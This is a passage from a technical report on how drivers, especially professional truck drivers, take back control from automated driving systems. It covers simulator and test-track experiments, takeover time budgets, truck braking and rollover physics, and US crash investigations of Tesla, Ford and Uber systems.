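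Both automated groups handled the car much more roughly than people who had been driving all along. After the request, peak acceleration from braking and steering combined averaged 6.81 meters per second squared in the 5-second group and 5.67 in the 7-second group, compared with 2.89 and 1.78 for manual drivers in the matching situations. Both differences between automated and manual driving were large and statistically significant, although the manual groups contained only five and eight people. The difference between the two automated groups was not statistically significant.

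Extra time did not fully make up for having been away from the driving. Drivers in the 7-second automated group had more time left after they first intervened than manual drivers in the 5-second condition, but they produced about twice the acceleration. The manual drivers already knew what was around them. A takeover that rough would be more dangerous in a loaded tractor-trailer, which is taller and heavier than the simulated car and much less stable when steered abruptly.

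Researchers measure the quality of a takeover in several ways. A common measure is minimum time to collision, the lowest value that time to collision reaches during the maneuver. Time to collision is the gap to the obstacle divided by the speed at which the vehicle is closing on it. A truck closing at 29 meters per second on a wreck 58 meters ahead has a time to collision of 2 seconds. Lane deviation measures how far the vehicle strays from its intended path, and peak deceleration measures how hard the driver brakes, which also affects the vehicles behind.

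A poor takeover can score well on a single measure. For example, a driver who slams on the brakes keeps the minimum time to collision high but may surprise the driver behind. Liang and colleagues counted 38 indicators in the papers they reviewed and found no accepted standard for combining them. They warn that researchers can reach opposite conclusions depending on which measure they choose.

Findings on age illustrate why takeover quality needs to be considered separately from takeover time. The meta-analysis found no clear effect of age on takeover time, but *Driving Behavior during Takeover Request of Autonomous Vehicle* cites work by Peng and Iwaki in which older drivers crashed more often after a takeover request and held their lane less steadily than younger ones.

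### How much time to allow

A driver who has just touched the brake still has to finish the maneuver. Liang and colleagues therefore divide the time budget into takeover time and a "takeover buffer", the time left once the driver is consciously in control. In the studies they reviewed, the budgets that researchers recommended had an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6.00 seconds, so most of the recommended time came after the driver's first input.

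The recommended time budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds. The experiments differed in speed, traffic and standards of success, and often could not have found a higher value. Of the 11 studies that Liang and colleagues list, 8 recommended the longest budget they had tested or a longer one, and 2 of those 8 had tested only one budget. A recommendation of 7 seconds based on a comparison of 4 and 7 seconds shows that 7 is better than 4, but not that it is enough.

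Some researchers consider shorter time budgets sufficient. The Level 2 experiment in *Assessing data imbalance correction methods and gaze entropy for collision prediction* used 5 seconds to collision as its less severe case because earlier work had found that this was enough time for drivers to take over. Those participants had to watch the road throughout, whereas Gold and colleagues' drivers had been looking at a screen. Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022) found in *It’s about time!* that earlier takeover requests enable safer responses to conflicts.

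Giving drivers more time may help only up to a point. Liang and colleagues describe an inverted U, in which results improve as the time budget grows, level off, and then slowly decline. A driver who sees no hazard for a long time after a takeover request may take it for a false alarm. The decline is less certain than the improvement, because much of it is expected in efficiency and comfort, and the review presents the curve as a hypothesis for future experiments to test.

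Liang and colleagues studied the buffer directly in a 2025 experiment. In a fixed-base simulator, 57 people aged 18 to 72 each took over nine times at 100 km/h (62 mph). The request always came 7 seconds before a collision scene, and the driver had to pass it and return to the right-hand lane. The nine trials combined three traffic densities, from an empty road to 20 vehicles per kilometer, with three levels of a memory task. Participants had a ten-minute practice drive, and each request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation took control.

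No drivers crashed, but denser traffic shortened the minimum time to collision and led drivers to brake harder, make larger steering movements and feel less safe. A harder memory task also shortened the minimum time to collision, but had no significant effect on braking or steering. Buffers of 5 to 6 seconds were associated with the best overall results, including the highest satisfaction and almost no perceived risk.

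Since the budget was always 7 seconds, a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds in that last result means that the driver took over within 1 to 2 seconds. The researchers did not assign the buffers. Drivers who reacted quickly may have been more skilled or more alert, or may have faced an easier scene, and any of these could also explain their smoother driving. The experiment therefore does not show that a slow driver would do as well if given the same 5 or 6 seconds.

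This result need not contradict that of Gold and colleagues, whose faster group drove worse, because the two experiments compare different things. A shorter time budget forces drivers to act sooner and leaves them less time overall, whereas acting sooner within a fixed budget leaves them more time. A short takeover time is therefore reassuring only when we also know the time budget and how the driver drove afterwards.

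Participants said how much more or less time they would have liked. Liang and colleagues fitted a line to their answers, with the preferred time budget equal to 0.86 times the takeover time plus 6.14 seconds. By this fit, a driver who takes 2.7 seconds to take over would want about 8.5 seconds, and one who takes 5 seconds would want about 10.4. A truck at 65 miles per hour covers almost 250 meters in 8.5 seconds.

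From this they propose an adaptive time budget. The system would predict how long the driver needs, perhaps from the traffic and whether the driver is looking at the road, and then add a buffer. Their rule adds 6.35 seconds when the predicted takeover time is 3 seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds when it is longer. Compared with drivers' stated preferences, the rule's average error was 13 percent lower than that of a fixed 7 seconds.

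The fixed 7-second budget used for comparison was easy to beat, because most participants wanted more time. A fixed budget of 8 or 9 seconds might also have done better, but the researchers did not test one. The adaptive rule can also give less time to a driver who is predicted to need more. A driver predicted to need 3.0 seconds would get 9.35, while one predicted to need 3.1 would get only 8.40. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody in the experiment drove with an adaptive budget. They intend it mainly for situations that are not time-critical, since the system has to request a takeover or take evasive action at once when another vehicle suddenly cuts in.

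Sensor range also limits the time budget. If a truck's sensors can identify a wreck 200 meters ahead, its driver has just under 7 seconds at 65 miles per hour. To give the driver 10 seconds, the truck would have to travel at about 45 miles per hour or receive an earlier warning from another vehicle or a traffic service. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend longer-range sensors and communication between vehicles.

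A system that can brake by itself can stop the truck more gently within the same 200 meters. If it starts braking at once from 65 miles per hour, it needs a steady deceleration of about 2.1 meters per second squared. If it holds its speed while an average driver takes 2.7 seconds to respond, about 122 meters remain, and the driver has to brake at 3.5 meters per second squared. A driver who takes 5 seconds has 55 meters left and would have to brake at 7.7 meters per second squared.

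## Experiments with professional truck drivers

Most takeover research has tested car drivers. Zhang (2021), in *Taking Back the Wheel*, notes that only three of the 129 studies in the takeover meta-analysis, which Zhang also led, involved truck automation. The thesis includes two simulator experiments with professional truck drivers. Two other experiments took place on a test track and a German motorway. Each of the four produced usable results from at most 22 drivers. A group of 20 has about a two-in-three chance of including none of the slowest 2 percent of drivers.

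### Urgent takeovers on a test track

*Take-over expectation and criticality in Level 3 automated driving* (Lotz, Russwinkel and Wohlfarth, 2020) reports an experiment with a real truck, a prototype Level 3 Mercedes-Benz. The researchers recruited 27 professional drivers and analyzed results from 20, all men, with an average age of 47. The truck drove itself at about 90 km/h (56 mph) along the straights of an oval track, with other vehicles around it. Drivers could play a geography quiz on a tablet in the center console. Each driver took over about 18 times in 45 minutes, including the practice laps.

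The researchers compared three situations. Near the end of a straight, a yellow warning counted down 10 seconds to the point where the driver had to steer through the curve. Elsewhere, a red warning told the driver to take over as soon as possible, although the truck kept driving normally. In the most urgent situation, the red warning came with a deliberate jerk of the steering that moved the truck about 20 centimeters to the right.

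After practice, drivers whose hands were off the wheel first steered or moved a pedal an average of 1.22 seconds after the yellow warning, 1.11 seconds after the red warning and 0.84 seconds after the jerk. The average across all three was 1.09 seconds, and the slowest took 2.31 seconds. On average, drivers looked at the road after 0.36 seconds and touched the wheel after 0.73 seconds. In about half of the yellow-warning takeovers, they were already looking at the road, probably because they knew the curve was coming.

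An earlier simulator study by the same group, from 2019, gave a similar result. Lotz and colleagues report that first reactions in its 755 urgent truck takeovers took 1.35 seconds on average, and that 99.7 percent took less than 2.82 seconds. The 2.82-second figure is the average plus three standard deviations. This method can miss the slowest responses when times are skewed, as takeover times usually are.

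Both averages are at most half the 2.72 seconds reported in the meta-analysis. Lotz and colleagues suggest that professional experience may partly explain the quick responses. The conditions also favored speed, because the drivers had rehearsed, knew that more requests were coming and could ignore the quiz. The researchers consider the times "most likely as quick as possible" for these situations.

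Safety rules kept obstacles off the track, so drivers did not have to choose a path around anything. A light push on the wheel counted as a reaction, and the jerk may have set off a reflex. The experiment did not measure how well drivers then held their lane. It therefore shows how soon a prepared driver can reach the controls, but not whether that driver could steer a truck past a wreck.

### Taking over at the driver's own pace

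In a truck platoon, a person drives the lead truck and one or more trucks follow it automatically, close enough to save fuel by reducing air resistance. Drivers in the following trucks have to take over when the platoon breaks up, for example before a motorway exit. Zhang studied this handover in a moving simulator fitted with a truck cab.

In the first experiment, 22 professional drivers followed a lead truck at 80 km/h (50 mph) with a gap of 0.8 seconds, or about 18 meters. The simulated system was Level 4, and drivers had no time limit for taking over. The system requested a takeover with a sound and a written message, and drivers pressed a button when they felt ready to drive. Before the request, they had watched the road for 4 minutes, used a handheld tablet for 8 minutes, or sat with their eyes closed for 8 minutes.

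| Before the request | Average time until the hands moved | Average time from then to the button | Average total | Slowest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the road | 0.78 s | 1.67 s | 2.45 s | 3.80 s |
| Using a handheld tablet | 0.91 s | 4.61 s | 5.53 s | 8.54 s |
| Eyes closed | 1.89 s | 3.53 s | 5.42 s | 11.31 s |

Tablet users noticed the takeover request almost as quickly as drivers who were watching the road, but then had to put the tablet away. Two of them also had to put on or take off their glasses. In six of the eyes-closed trials, drivers had leaned back and first had to adjust the seat. The second experiment, with another 22 drivers, replaced the handheld tablet with a mounted one, and drivers took control 2.8 seconds sooner on average. A truck company could get much of that improvement by mounting the screen in the cab.

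After pressing the button, drivers in both experiments needed 10 to 20 seconds to steady the truck's speed and position in the lane, and more than a minute to build up their preferred distance from the truck ahead. Zhang also tested whether they could deal with a hazard during this period. In the first experiment, the lead truck braked hard three seconds after the driver took over. All the drivers braked in time, whether they had been watching the road or using the tablet.

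Zhang then compared these truck drivers with 18 car drivers who had done the same test in the same simulator with a car cab. Total takeover times did not differ significantly. Truck drivers took longer to move their hands to the controls, perhaps because they were older and had more room in the cab, but they responded sooner when the vehicle ahead braked. When they had been using the tablet, truck drivers took 1.03 seconds on average to brake and car drivers took 1.86. The car drivers were traveling faster, at 100 km/h, so professional skill may not explain the whole difference.

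When trucks in a platoon follow each other very closely, the automation must do the emergency braking, because even an alert driver is too slow. Zhang describes Japanese experiments in which drivers followed 0.45 seconds behind another truck at 80 km/h. They took about 0.6 seconds to brake, even though they knew they had to do so as soon as its brake lights came on. If both trucks brake equally hard, the follower avoids a collision only if its driver reacts within the time gap, so in these experiments the following truck had to brake harder than the one in front.

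The handover can itself distract drivers. *Driver Situation Awareness and Perceived Sleepiness during Truck Platoon Driving* (Castritius, Schubert and colleagues, 2021) recorded where ten professional drivers looked while driving in a two-truck platoon between Munich and Nuremberg. The following truck had Level 2 automation. In the first 30 seconds after the trucks began to separate, its driver spent 55 percent of the time looking at the road ahead and 42 percent looking at the platoon display. The lead driver also looked at the display about 40 percent of the time, so at times neither driver may have been watching the road. The researchers suggest projecting the information into the driver's forward view.

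### Resting or sleeping while the truck drives

If a driver could sleep on board and then take over, one person could cover a much longer trip, which would greatly affect cost. The eyes-closed trials give some evidence on whether drivers could do this, although Zhang warns that closing the eyes does not reproduce sleep. In both experiments, every takeover slower than 8.6 seconds came from a driver who appeared to have fallen asleep. The slowest took 13.27 seconds. Another driver seemed confused for the first few seconds after waking.

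A more serious problem appeared in the second experiment, in which the lead truck braked as soon as the driver pressed the button. One driver who had been resting with eyes closed responded too late and hit the truck. Drivers chose when to take over, so this one had signaled readiness but could not handle the next hazard. The danger was hard to see in the average braking times, which were 1.19 seconds for drivers who had closed their eyes and 1.09 seconds for those who had been watching the road, a difference that was not statistically significant.

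These drivers had rested for 4 to 8 minutes, whereas a driver in a sleeper berth may rest for 7 hours. People woken from deep sleep can remain groggy for many minutes (sleep inertia). A woken driver must also get back to the driver's seat and work out what the traffic is doing. Zhang cites a laboratory study in which even people who had not been asleep needed up to 20 seconds to understand a traffic scene on video.

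Drivers may also become drowsy without meaning to. In *Asleep at the automated wheel*, a study of automated driving in general, Vogelpohl, Kühn and colleagues observed signs of fatigue in drivers' faces after 15 to 35 minutes of automation. Manual drivers showed similar signs only if they were short of sleep, and only after about 40 minutes. Several drivers in the automated group closed their eyes for long periods. About 30 percent of those short of sleep took longer to switch off the automation when asked, averaging 3.2 seconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for drivers after a long drive.

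On the motorway, however, Castritius and colleagues found that truck drivers did not rate themselves as sleepier after platoon driving than after manual driving, although they cite a simulator study in which platoon drivers did. The motorway drives gave drivers more to do because traffic and technical faults repeatedly broke up the platoon. The recordings contained 495 coupling and decoupling intervals over 33 drives. Drivers on a system that runs for hours without interruption would have less to keep them awake. Self-ratings can also miss brief lapses.

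None of this supports letting a Level 3 driver sleep. A company could let the driver of a Level 4 truck sleep, but it would have to plan the handover well in advance. At 65 miles per hour, allowing 20 minutes for waking and recovery would mean waking the driver about 22 miles before the exit.

The 20 minutes is an assumption for this example, and a company would need trials with drivers woken after hours of sleep to set a safe figure. Zhang suggests waking drivers with a series of warnings, and would allow sleep only where the system can guarantee safe driving over longer periods. Dozing in the driver's seat would still count against the driver's permitted hours.

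### Why abrupt steering is dangerous in a loaded truck

Truck drivers generally leave longer gaps and change lanes more gently than car drivers, because their vehicles are harder to maneuver. A truck driver who takes over from the automation in a hurry may not have time to do either.

Braking distance grows with the square of speed. In Zhang's simulator, the truck drivers' hardest braking averaged about 6.1 meters per second squared. If a truck could hold that rate, it would stop in about 40 meters from 50 miles per hour and 69 meters (227 feet) from 65. Worn brakes, a wet road or a downhill slope would lengthen the stop. Air brakes also take a moment to build pressure, and each half second of delay adds nearly 15 meters at 65 miles per hour.

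Steering sharply can tip the truck over. A rigid vehicle starts to tip when its sideways acceleration exceeds *g* × *t* / 2*h*, where *g* is gravity, *t* the distance between the left and right wheels, and *h* the height of the center of gravity. For a loaded trailer with wheels 1.9 meters apart and a center of gravity 2 meters high, the limit is:

9.81 × 1.9 / (2 × 2) = 4.7 meters per second squared.

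A real trailer tips at a lower sideways acceleration than a rigid one would, because its tires and suspension let the load lean outwards. A smooth change into a lane 3.6 meters to the side has a peak sideways acceleration of about 2π × 3.6 / *T*², where *T* is the duration in seconds. The peak is 2.5 meters per second squared if the change takes 3 seconds, about half the rollover limit, and 5.7 if it takes 2 seconds, which is enough to roll the truck.

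The trailer adds two further dangers. When a driver swerves one way and quickly back, the trailer can swing harder than the tractor, so its wheels may lift before the driver feels anything wrong in the cab. If the driver also brakes hard, wheels may lock and slide. A sliding trailer can swing into the next lane, or the trailer can jackknife, pushing the tractor round until the two fold together. Modern anti-lock brakes reduce this risk but do not remove it.

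### A takeover at 65 miles per hour

Suppose a truck traveling at 65 miles per hour issues a takeover request 7 seconds, or 203 meters, before it would reach a wreck. The truck holds its speed until the driver responds, and the driver then brakes in a straight line. The table uses response times from the truck experiments and two braking rates. The higher rate, 6.1 meters per second squared, is the simulator figure, and the lower, 4, is an assumption for poorer conditions.

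| Driver | Response time | Distance left | Braking at 6.1 m/s² | Braking at 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average on the test track | 1.09 s | 172 m | Stops 103 m before the wreck | Stops 66 m before the wreck |
| Average after watching the road | 2.45 s | 132 m | Stops 63 m before the wreck | Stops 27 m before the wreck |
| Average after resting with eyes closed | 5.42 s | 46 m | Hits the wreck at 38 mph | Hits the wreck at 49 mph |
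| Slowest after resting with eyes closed | 13.27 s | None | Hits the wreck at 65 mph | Hits the wreck at 65 mph |

The last three times come from drivers who faced no danger and could take as long as they liked. An awake driver would probably respond faster to an emergency, but a sleeping driver first has to wake up.

The driver who responds after 5.42 seconds may be tempted to swerve. At 65 miles per hour, the truck would cover the remaining 46 meters in only 1.6 seconds, and a full lane change in that time would require about 9 meters per second squared of sideways acceleration, nearly twice the tipping limit. Braking in a straight line would still end in a serious crash, but at a much lower speed, whereas swerving could roll the truck at close to full speed and throw it across the next lane.

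A driver who responds late can still avoid a crash if the system slows the truck before the driver takes over. If the truck brakes at a gentle 2 meters per second squared from the moment of the request, the same driver takes over at 41 miles per hour with 75 meters left. The driver could then stop before the wreck by braking only slightly harder, at 2.2 meters per second squared.

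## Supervised automation on public roads: driver behaviour and crashes

Evidence on how drivers behave on public roads comes from cameras in cars, crash and insurance records, and investigations of individual crashes. Nearly all of it concerns Level 2 cars. Two crashes of test vehicles, one of them a truck, show how people perform when they are paid to supervise.

### Where drivers look

In *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, Morando, Gershon and colleagues at MIT (2021) compared where drivers looked before and after they switched off Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, on 290 occasions during everyday highway driving. None was an emergency. While Autopilot was on, drivers looked away from the road for longer at a time, and more often at things unrelated to driving. Of the glances down or towards the center console, 22 percent lasted more than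 2 seconds. Drivers did not compensate by looking at the road for longer in between.

Morando and colleagues measured a shift in drivers' attention but did not show that drivers missed hazards because of it. Their data cover only the moments around takeovers that drivers chose to make, and a driver may look away because the road is clear. CleanTechnica (2021) therefore had some justification for objecting to some headlines' claim that the study had caught every Autopilot user being inattentive.

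In another MIT study, *Drivers’ Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*, Gershon, Mehler and Reimer followed fourteen drivers whose Level 2 cars sometimes switched off the automation themselves. When this happened, the drivers' glances at the road became shorter and they looked back and forth between the road and the instrument cluster (also reported in Gershon, Mehler and Reimer, 2023). The researchers suggest that the drivers were trying to find out what the system was doing. The truck drivers in the German platoon trial also spent much of the handover looking at a display.

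### How habits change within a month

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, worked with MIT to follow drivers for several weeks. PropertyCasualty360 (2020) reports that in the first trial, ten people drove a Land Rover with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and following distance. Another ten drove a Volvo that also had Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that keeps the car in its lane.

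At first, drivers showed signs of disengagement about equally often with and without the automation, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. After a month, those using Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely to show such signs as at the start. The change was smaller with cruise control alone. Ian Reagan, who led the study, says in The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Study Underlines the Perils of Driver Disengagement* (2020) that after a month Pilot Assist users were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

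*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, a later analysis, covered three groups of Volvo drivers, with 10, 10 and 9 people. It found that in the second half of the month, drivers were more likely to be distracted or hands-free with Pilot Assist than when driving manually. The pattern over time varied between groups. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, the third group did not get worse during the month, but its drivers were distracted for more than 30 percent of the time they used the system. The car's software had changed between groups, and Reagan could not say whether this explained the differences.

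Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, studied how drivers respond when a car reminds them to pay attention. Fourteen people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Over about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, they triggered 3,858 reminders, or roughly one every three miles. A nudge of the steering wheel was enough to silence most of them. Drivers learned the sequence of reminders and fitted other activities around it, so a prompt response to a reminder is poor evidence that a driver is watching the road.

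These are small groups of volunteers who knew cameras were recording them, and a month is short compared with a truck driver's career. A freight company can set rules for its drivers and review recordings of them, oversight that private car owners rarely face, but its drivers would use the system for far longer each day.

### Crash rates and safeguard ratings

Distraction matters less if the automation prevents more crashes than it causes. In 2024, IIHS compared the crash rates of cars that had Level 2 systems with those of the same or similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking. The cars were Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reports that the cars with Level 2 systems did not have lower crash rates once IIHS had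 controlled for factors such as headlight quality and visibility. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), an affiliate of IIHS, studied insurance claims and also found no clear extra benefit from partial automation.

The two results give a truck company no reason to expect fewer crashes simply from adding lane centering to emergency braking, but they don't show that partial automation makes cars more dangerous. Both compare cars by whether they have the system, regardless of whether the driver was using it. If drivers use a system for 20 percent of their miles and crashes are spread evenly, a system that halved the crash rate while in use would reduce total crashes by only 10 percent. A reduction or increase of that size can be hard to detect. The systems were also early ones.

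In March 2024, IIHS also rated the safeguards meant to keep drivers involved. Its criteria include whether the car monitors both the driver's eyes and hands, how quickly its warnings escalate, and whether drivers can use the automation with their seat belt off or emergency braking disabled. Of 14 systems, IIHS rated none good, one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor (results also covered in Motor1's *IIHS: Drivers 'More Likely To Multitask'*). IIHS rated the safeguards' design and has not yet shown that cars with better ratings crash less.

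### NHTSA's Autopilot investigation

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, began examining Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021 after a series of crashes into vehicles at emergency scenes (NHTSA, *PE21-020 Upgrade to EA22-002 Detailed Summary*). Fortune (2022) reported early findings from the crashes captured on video. Drivers should have been able to see the emergency vehicles for an average of 8 seconds before impact. Many had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required, but did nothing to avoid the crash. Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact on average, too late to serve as a takeover request.

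By the end of its investigation, NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. Its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) excludes 377 of these because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was unrelated to the crash or not fully engaged, or the evidence was unclear. In 211 of the remaining 579, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. These crashes killed 14 people.

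For 109 frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have had to see the hazard.

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

More than half of these drivers had at least 5 seconds, the shorter time budget in Gold and colleagues' experiment, though at Level 2 they could not rely on an alert. NHTSA could also examine how drivers responded in 135 incidents. Drivers braked less than a second before the crash or not at all in 82 percent of these incidents, and steered less than a second before the crash or not at all in 78 percent.

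Five seconds would leave a truck little room to stop. At 65 miles per hour, the obstacle would be 145 meters away. If the driver began braking after 1.5 seconds and the truck slowed at 6.1 meters per second squared, the deceleration from Zhang's simulator, it would stop in about 113 meters. At 4 meters per second squared, it would need about 149 meters and would hit the obstacle at low speed.

Besides the frontal crashes, NHTSA found 55 crashes, among the 446 it examined most closely, in which drivers appeared to have unknowingly switched off the automatic steering by turning the wheel, while cruise control kept the car moving. In 43 of these, the crash came within 5 seconds of the override. In another 53 of the 446, the car lost grip on a wet or otherwise slippery road and usually left its lane almost at once. Watching the road would do little to help drivers in the first group unless they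 also knew that the automatic steering was off.

NHTSA concluded that Autopilot combined a weak system for keeping drivers engaged with permissive operating conditions. The drivers who crashed had generally met Tesla's monitoring criteria. Tesla issued a recall in December 2023, acknowledging that its controls might be insufficient in some circumstances. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) closed the investigation and reported 467 crashes involving frontal impacts, loss of grip or unintended overrides.

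The recall remedy was a software change, and NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 affected vehicles as having received it. These figures count installations and do not show whether drivers pay more attention. NHTSA opened a separate inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate.

### Two crashes with Ford's BlueCruise

BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved highways. It uses a camera to check where they are looking instead of relying on steering-wheel nudges. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but cannot issue regulations, examined two fatal crashes from early 2024 in which BlueCruise was engaged.

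In San Antonio, Texas, a Ford was traveling at 74.7 miles per hour in the center lane of Interstate 10 just before 10 p.m. A Honda had stopped in the same lane. The car ahead of the Ford changed lanes quickly and missed the Honda. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered, and the crash killed the Honda's driver.

The camera system recorded the Ford driver's gaze for the last 5 seconds before the crash, during which the car covered about 167 meters. He looked mostly at the center screen, for 1 to 1.6 seconds at a time. His three glances at the road totaled at most 0.4 seconds. The system still classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence, and gave no alert in that time. It warned drivers only after 5 seconds without a look at the road, and a forward glance of 0.2 seconds reset the timer. According to the NTSB, the Ford driver was distracted and relied too much on the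 automation. Investigators also found that alcohol had impaired the Honda's driver, which may have contributed to the crash.

A week later in Philadelphia, after 3 a.m., another Ford was traveling at about 72 mph through a work zone with a 45 mph limit. Two cars had stopped in the left lane. The driver ahead of the Ford swerved around them but lost control and struck the roadside barriers. The Ford then hit the stopped cars, killing both of their drivers. Again, neither the system nor the driver braked or steered.

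The NTSB found that the Ford's driver was impaired, speeding and disengaged from driving, likely because of phone use and overreliance on the automation. The camera system could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in the same line of sight. An exact rule about gaze direction can therefore miss both brief glances that take in little and long looks at the wrong object. The NTSB called for changes to BlueCruise and for federal performance requirements for driver monitoring.

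The cars' emergency braking did not help either. According to the NTSB, these systems could not handle a stationary vehicle at night and at highway speed. The NTSB calculates that a car traveling at 74 miles per hour would hit an obstacle at about 39 if it began braking hard 146 feet away. In research the NTSB cites, the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision falls from about 76 percent at 74 miles per hour to less than 1 percent at 39. These figures are for passenger cars, and a loaded truck could not brake as hard.

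### Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also handles city streets and intersections but is still Level 2. Two recent NHTSA investigations into FSD raise different questions about what a supervisor can do.

The first investigation concerns poor visibility. Glare, dust or fog can impair the cameras FSD relies on, and the system is supposed to detect this and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect the conditions or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla estimated that a later software update might have affected three of the nine. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, in which it examines a suspected defect in more depth and may then seek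 a recall. The agency will assess whether FSD alerts drivers early enough for them to respond (NHTSA, 2026). The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles (Digital Trends, *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, 2026).

The second is about abrupt mistakes. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) describes cars that drove through red lights or moved into oncoming lanes. When it opened the case in October 2025, the agency had 58 incident reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Some drivers appear to have had little warning or chance to intervene. In at least some incidents the car stopped at the red light and then drove through it, and a driver could easily have taken the stop as a sign that the system was working properly. NHTSA asked Tesla for detailed records in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025).

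Reports of crashes have continued, although the role of the automation is not always clear. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, described federal filings with much of the detail redacted. Investigators of another fatal crash confirmed that the driver had overridden FSD (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). A month before the filings came to light, a Tesla drove through a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but Digital Trends notes that investigators had not confirmed it was on.

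### Paid safety drivers in Tempe and on Interstate 10

A safety driver's only job is to supervise the automation, and the employer can choose, train and monitor the driver. Uber did little to monitor its safety drivers before one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018. She was walking a bicycle across a wide road at night. The NTSB's 2019 report reconstructs the crash.

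The car was traveling at about 45 miles per hour, and its system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. About 1.2 seconds before impact, it detected that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any hard braking, to keep the car from reacting to false alarms, and had switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

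The safety driver had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and concluded that an attentive driver would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also criticized Uber, which had cameras in its cars but rarely reviewed the recordings, and which had cut the crew from two people to one some months earlier. After the crash, Uber returned to two-person crews and began monitoring them in real time.

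On April 6, 2022, a truck from TuSimple, a developer of automated trucks, crashed even though an engineer was in the cab with the safety driver. The truck was traveling at about 65 miles per hour on Interstate 10 near Tucson, Arizona. Soon after they engaged the automated system, the truck veered left across the highway and struck a concrete barrier. Nobody was hurt.

TuSimple blamed human error, because the crew had not properly restarted the system before engaging it. The *Wall Street Journal* obtained the company's internal report and wrote that the truck had carried out a steering command about two and a half minutes old. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University told the newspaper that the system should have rejected old commands and never have allowed such a sharp turn at that speed. The available account of the crash comes from the company and the press, not from a full NTSB investigation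 like the one into the Tempe crash.

Such a fault leaves the driver little time to respond. Suppose a truck suddenly steers left with a sideways acceleration of 2 meters per second squared, and a barrier or another vehicle is 3.6 meters away, the width of a lane. To stop the sideways movement in time with an equally strong correction, the driver must begin within 1.34 seconds (the square root of 3.6 / 2). That is only half a second longer than the 0.84 seconds that drivers on the Mercedes-Benz test track took on average to respond to a much smaller jerk of the steering, and those drivers had been rehearsing takeovers.

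The safety driver in Tempe had time to react but was not watching, a problem that training and cameras help with. On Interstate 10, even a watchful driver would have had very little time, and only better checks within the automated system can reliably solve that problem.

### What crash files leave out

Crash investigators see almost none of the cases in which supervision works. If supervisors missed ten failures in a year and every miss ended in a crash, investigators would receive the same ten files whether the supervisors had caught 90 other failures (a miss rate of 10 percent) or 9,990 (0.1 percent).

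Drivers do step in successfully. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, interviewed 103 people who used Autopilot or a test version of FSD. The drivers described taking over when they expected a failure, disliked what the car was doing, or thought the road or weather unsuitable. The interviews show that many interventions happen before any system would record an emergency. They cannot establish how often drivers intervene in time, and people may forget or never notice their own lapses.

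Test fleets provide better counter-evidence because the companies running them log every mile. In 2020, Waymo published data on 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, Arizona, nearly all of it with trained safety drivers. It reported 18 actual collisions or minor contacts. Waymo also simulated what the car would have done each time a safety driver took over, and found another 29 contacts that the drivers had apparently prevented. It expected none of the 47 to cause severe injuries. Waymo ran the simulations itself, which limits how independent the evidence is. The cars also drove mainly on city and suburban streets, so the results cannot be applied directly to heavy trucks on highways. They do show that trained supervisors can catch failures over a large number of miles.

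Official crash counts are also a poor basis for comparing systems. According to NHTSA, manufacturers in the United States must report a Level 2 crash if the system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash was serious enough, for example if an airbag deployed or someone died. A crash can therefore be counted even if the driver had already taken over. Manufacturers can report only the crashes they learn about. Tesla, whose cars transmit crash data automatically, accounted for 2,439 reports between July 2021 and December 2025, about 85 percent of the total. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from an online forum. The NTSB concludes that the database probably misses many crashes.

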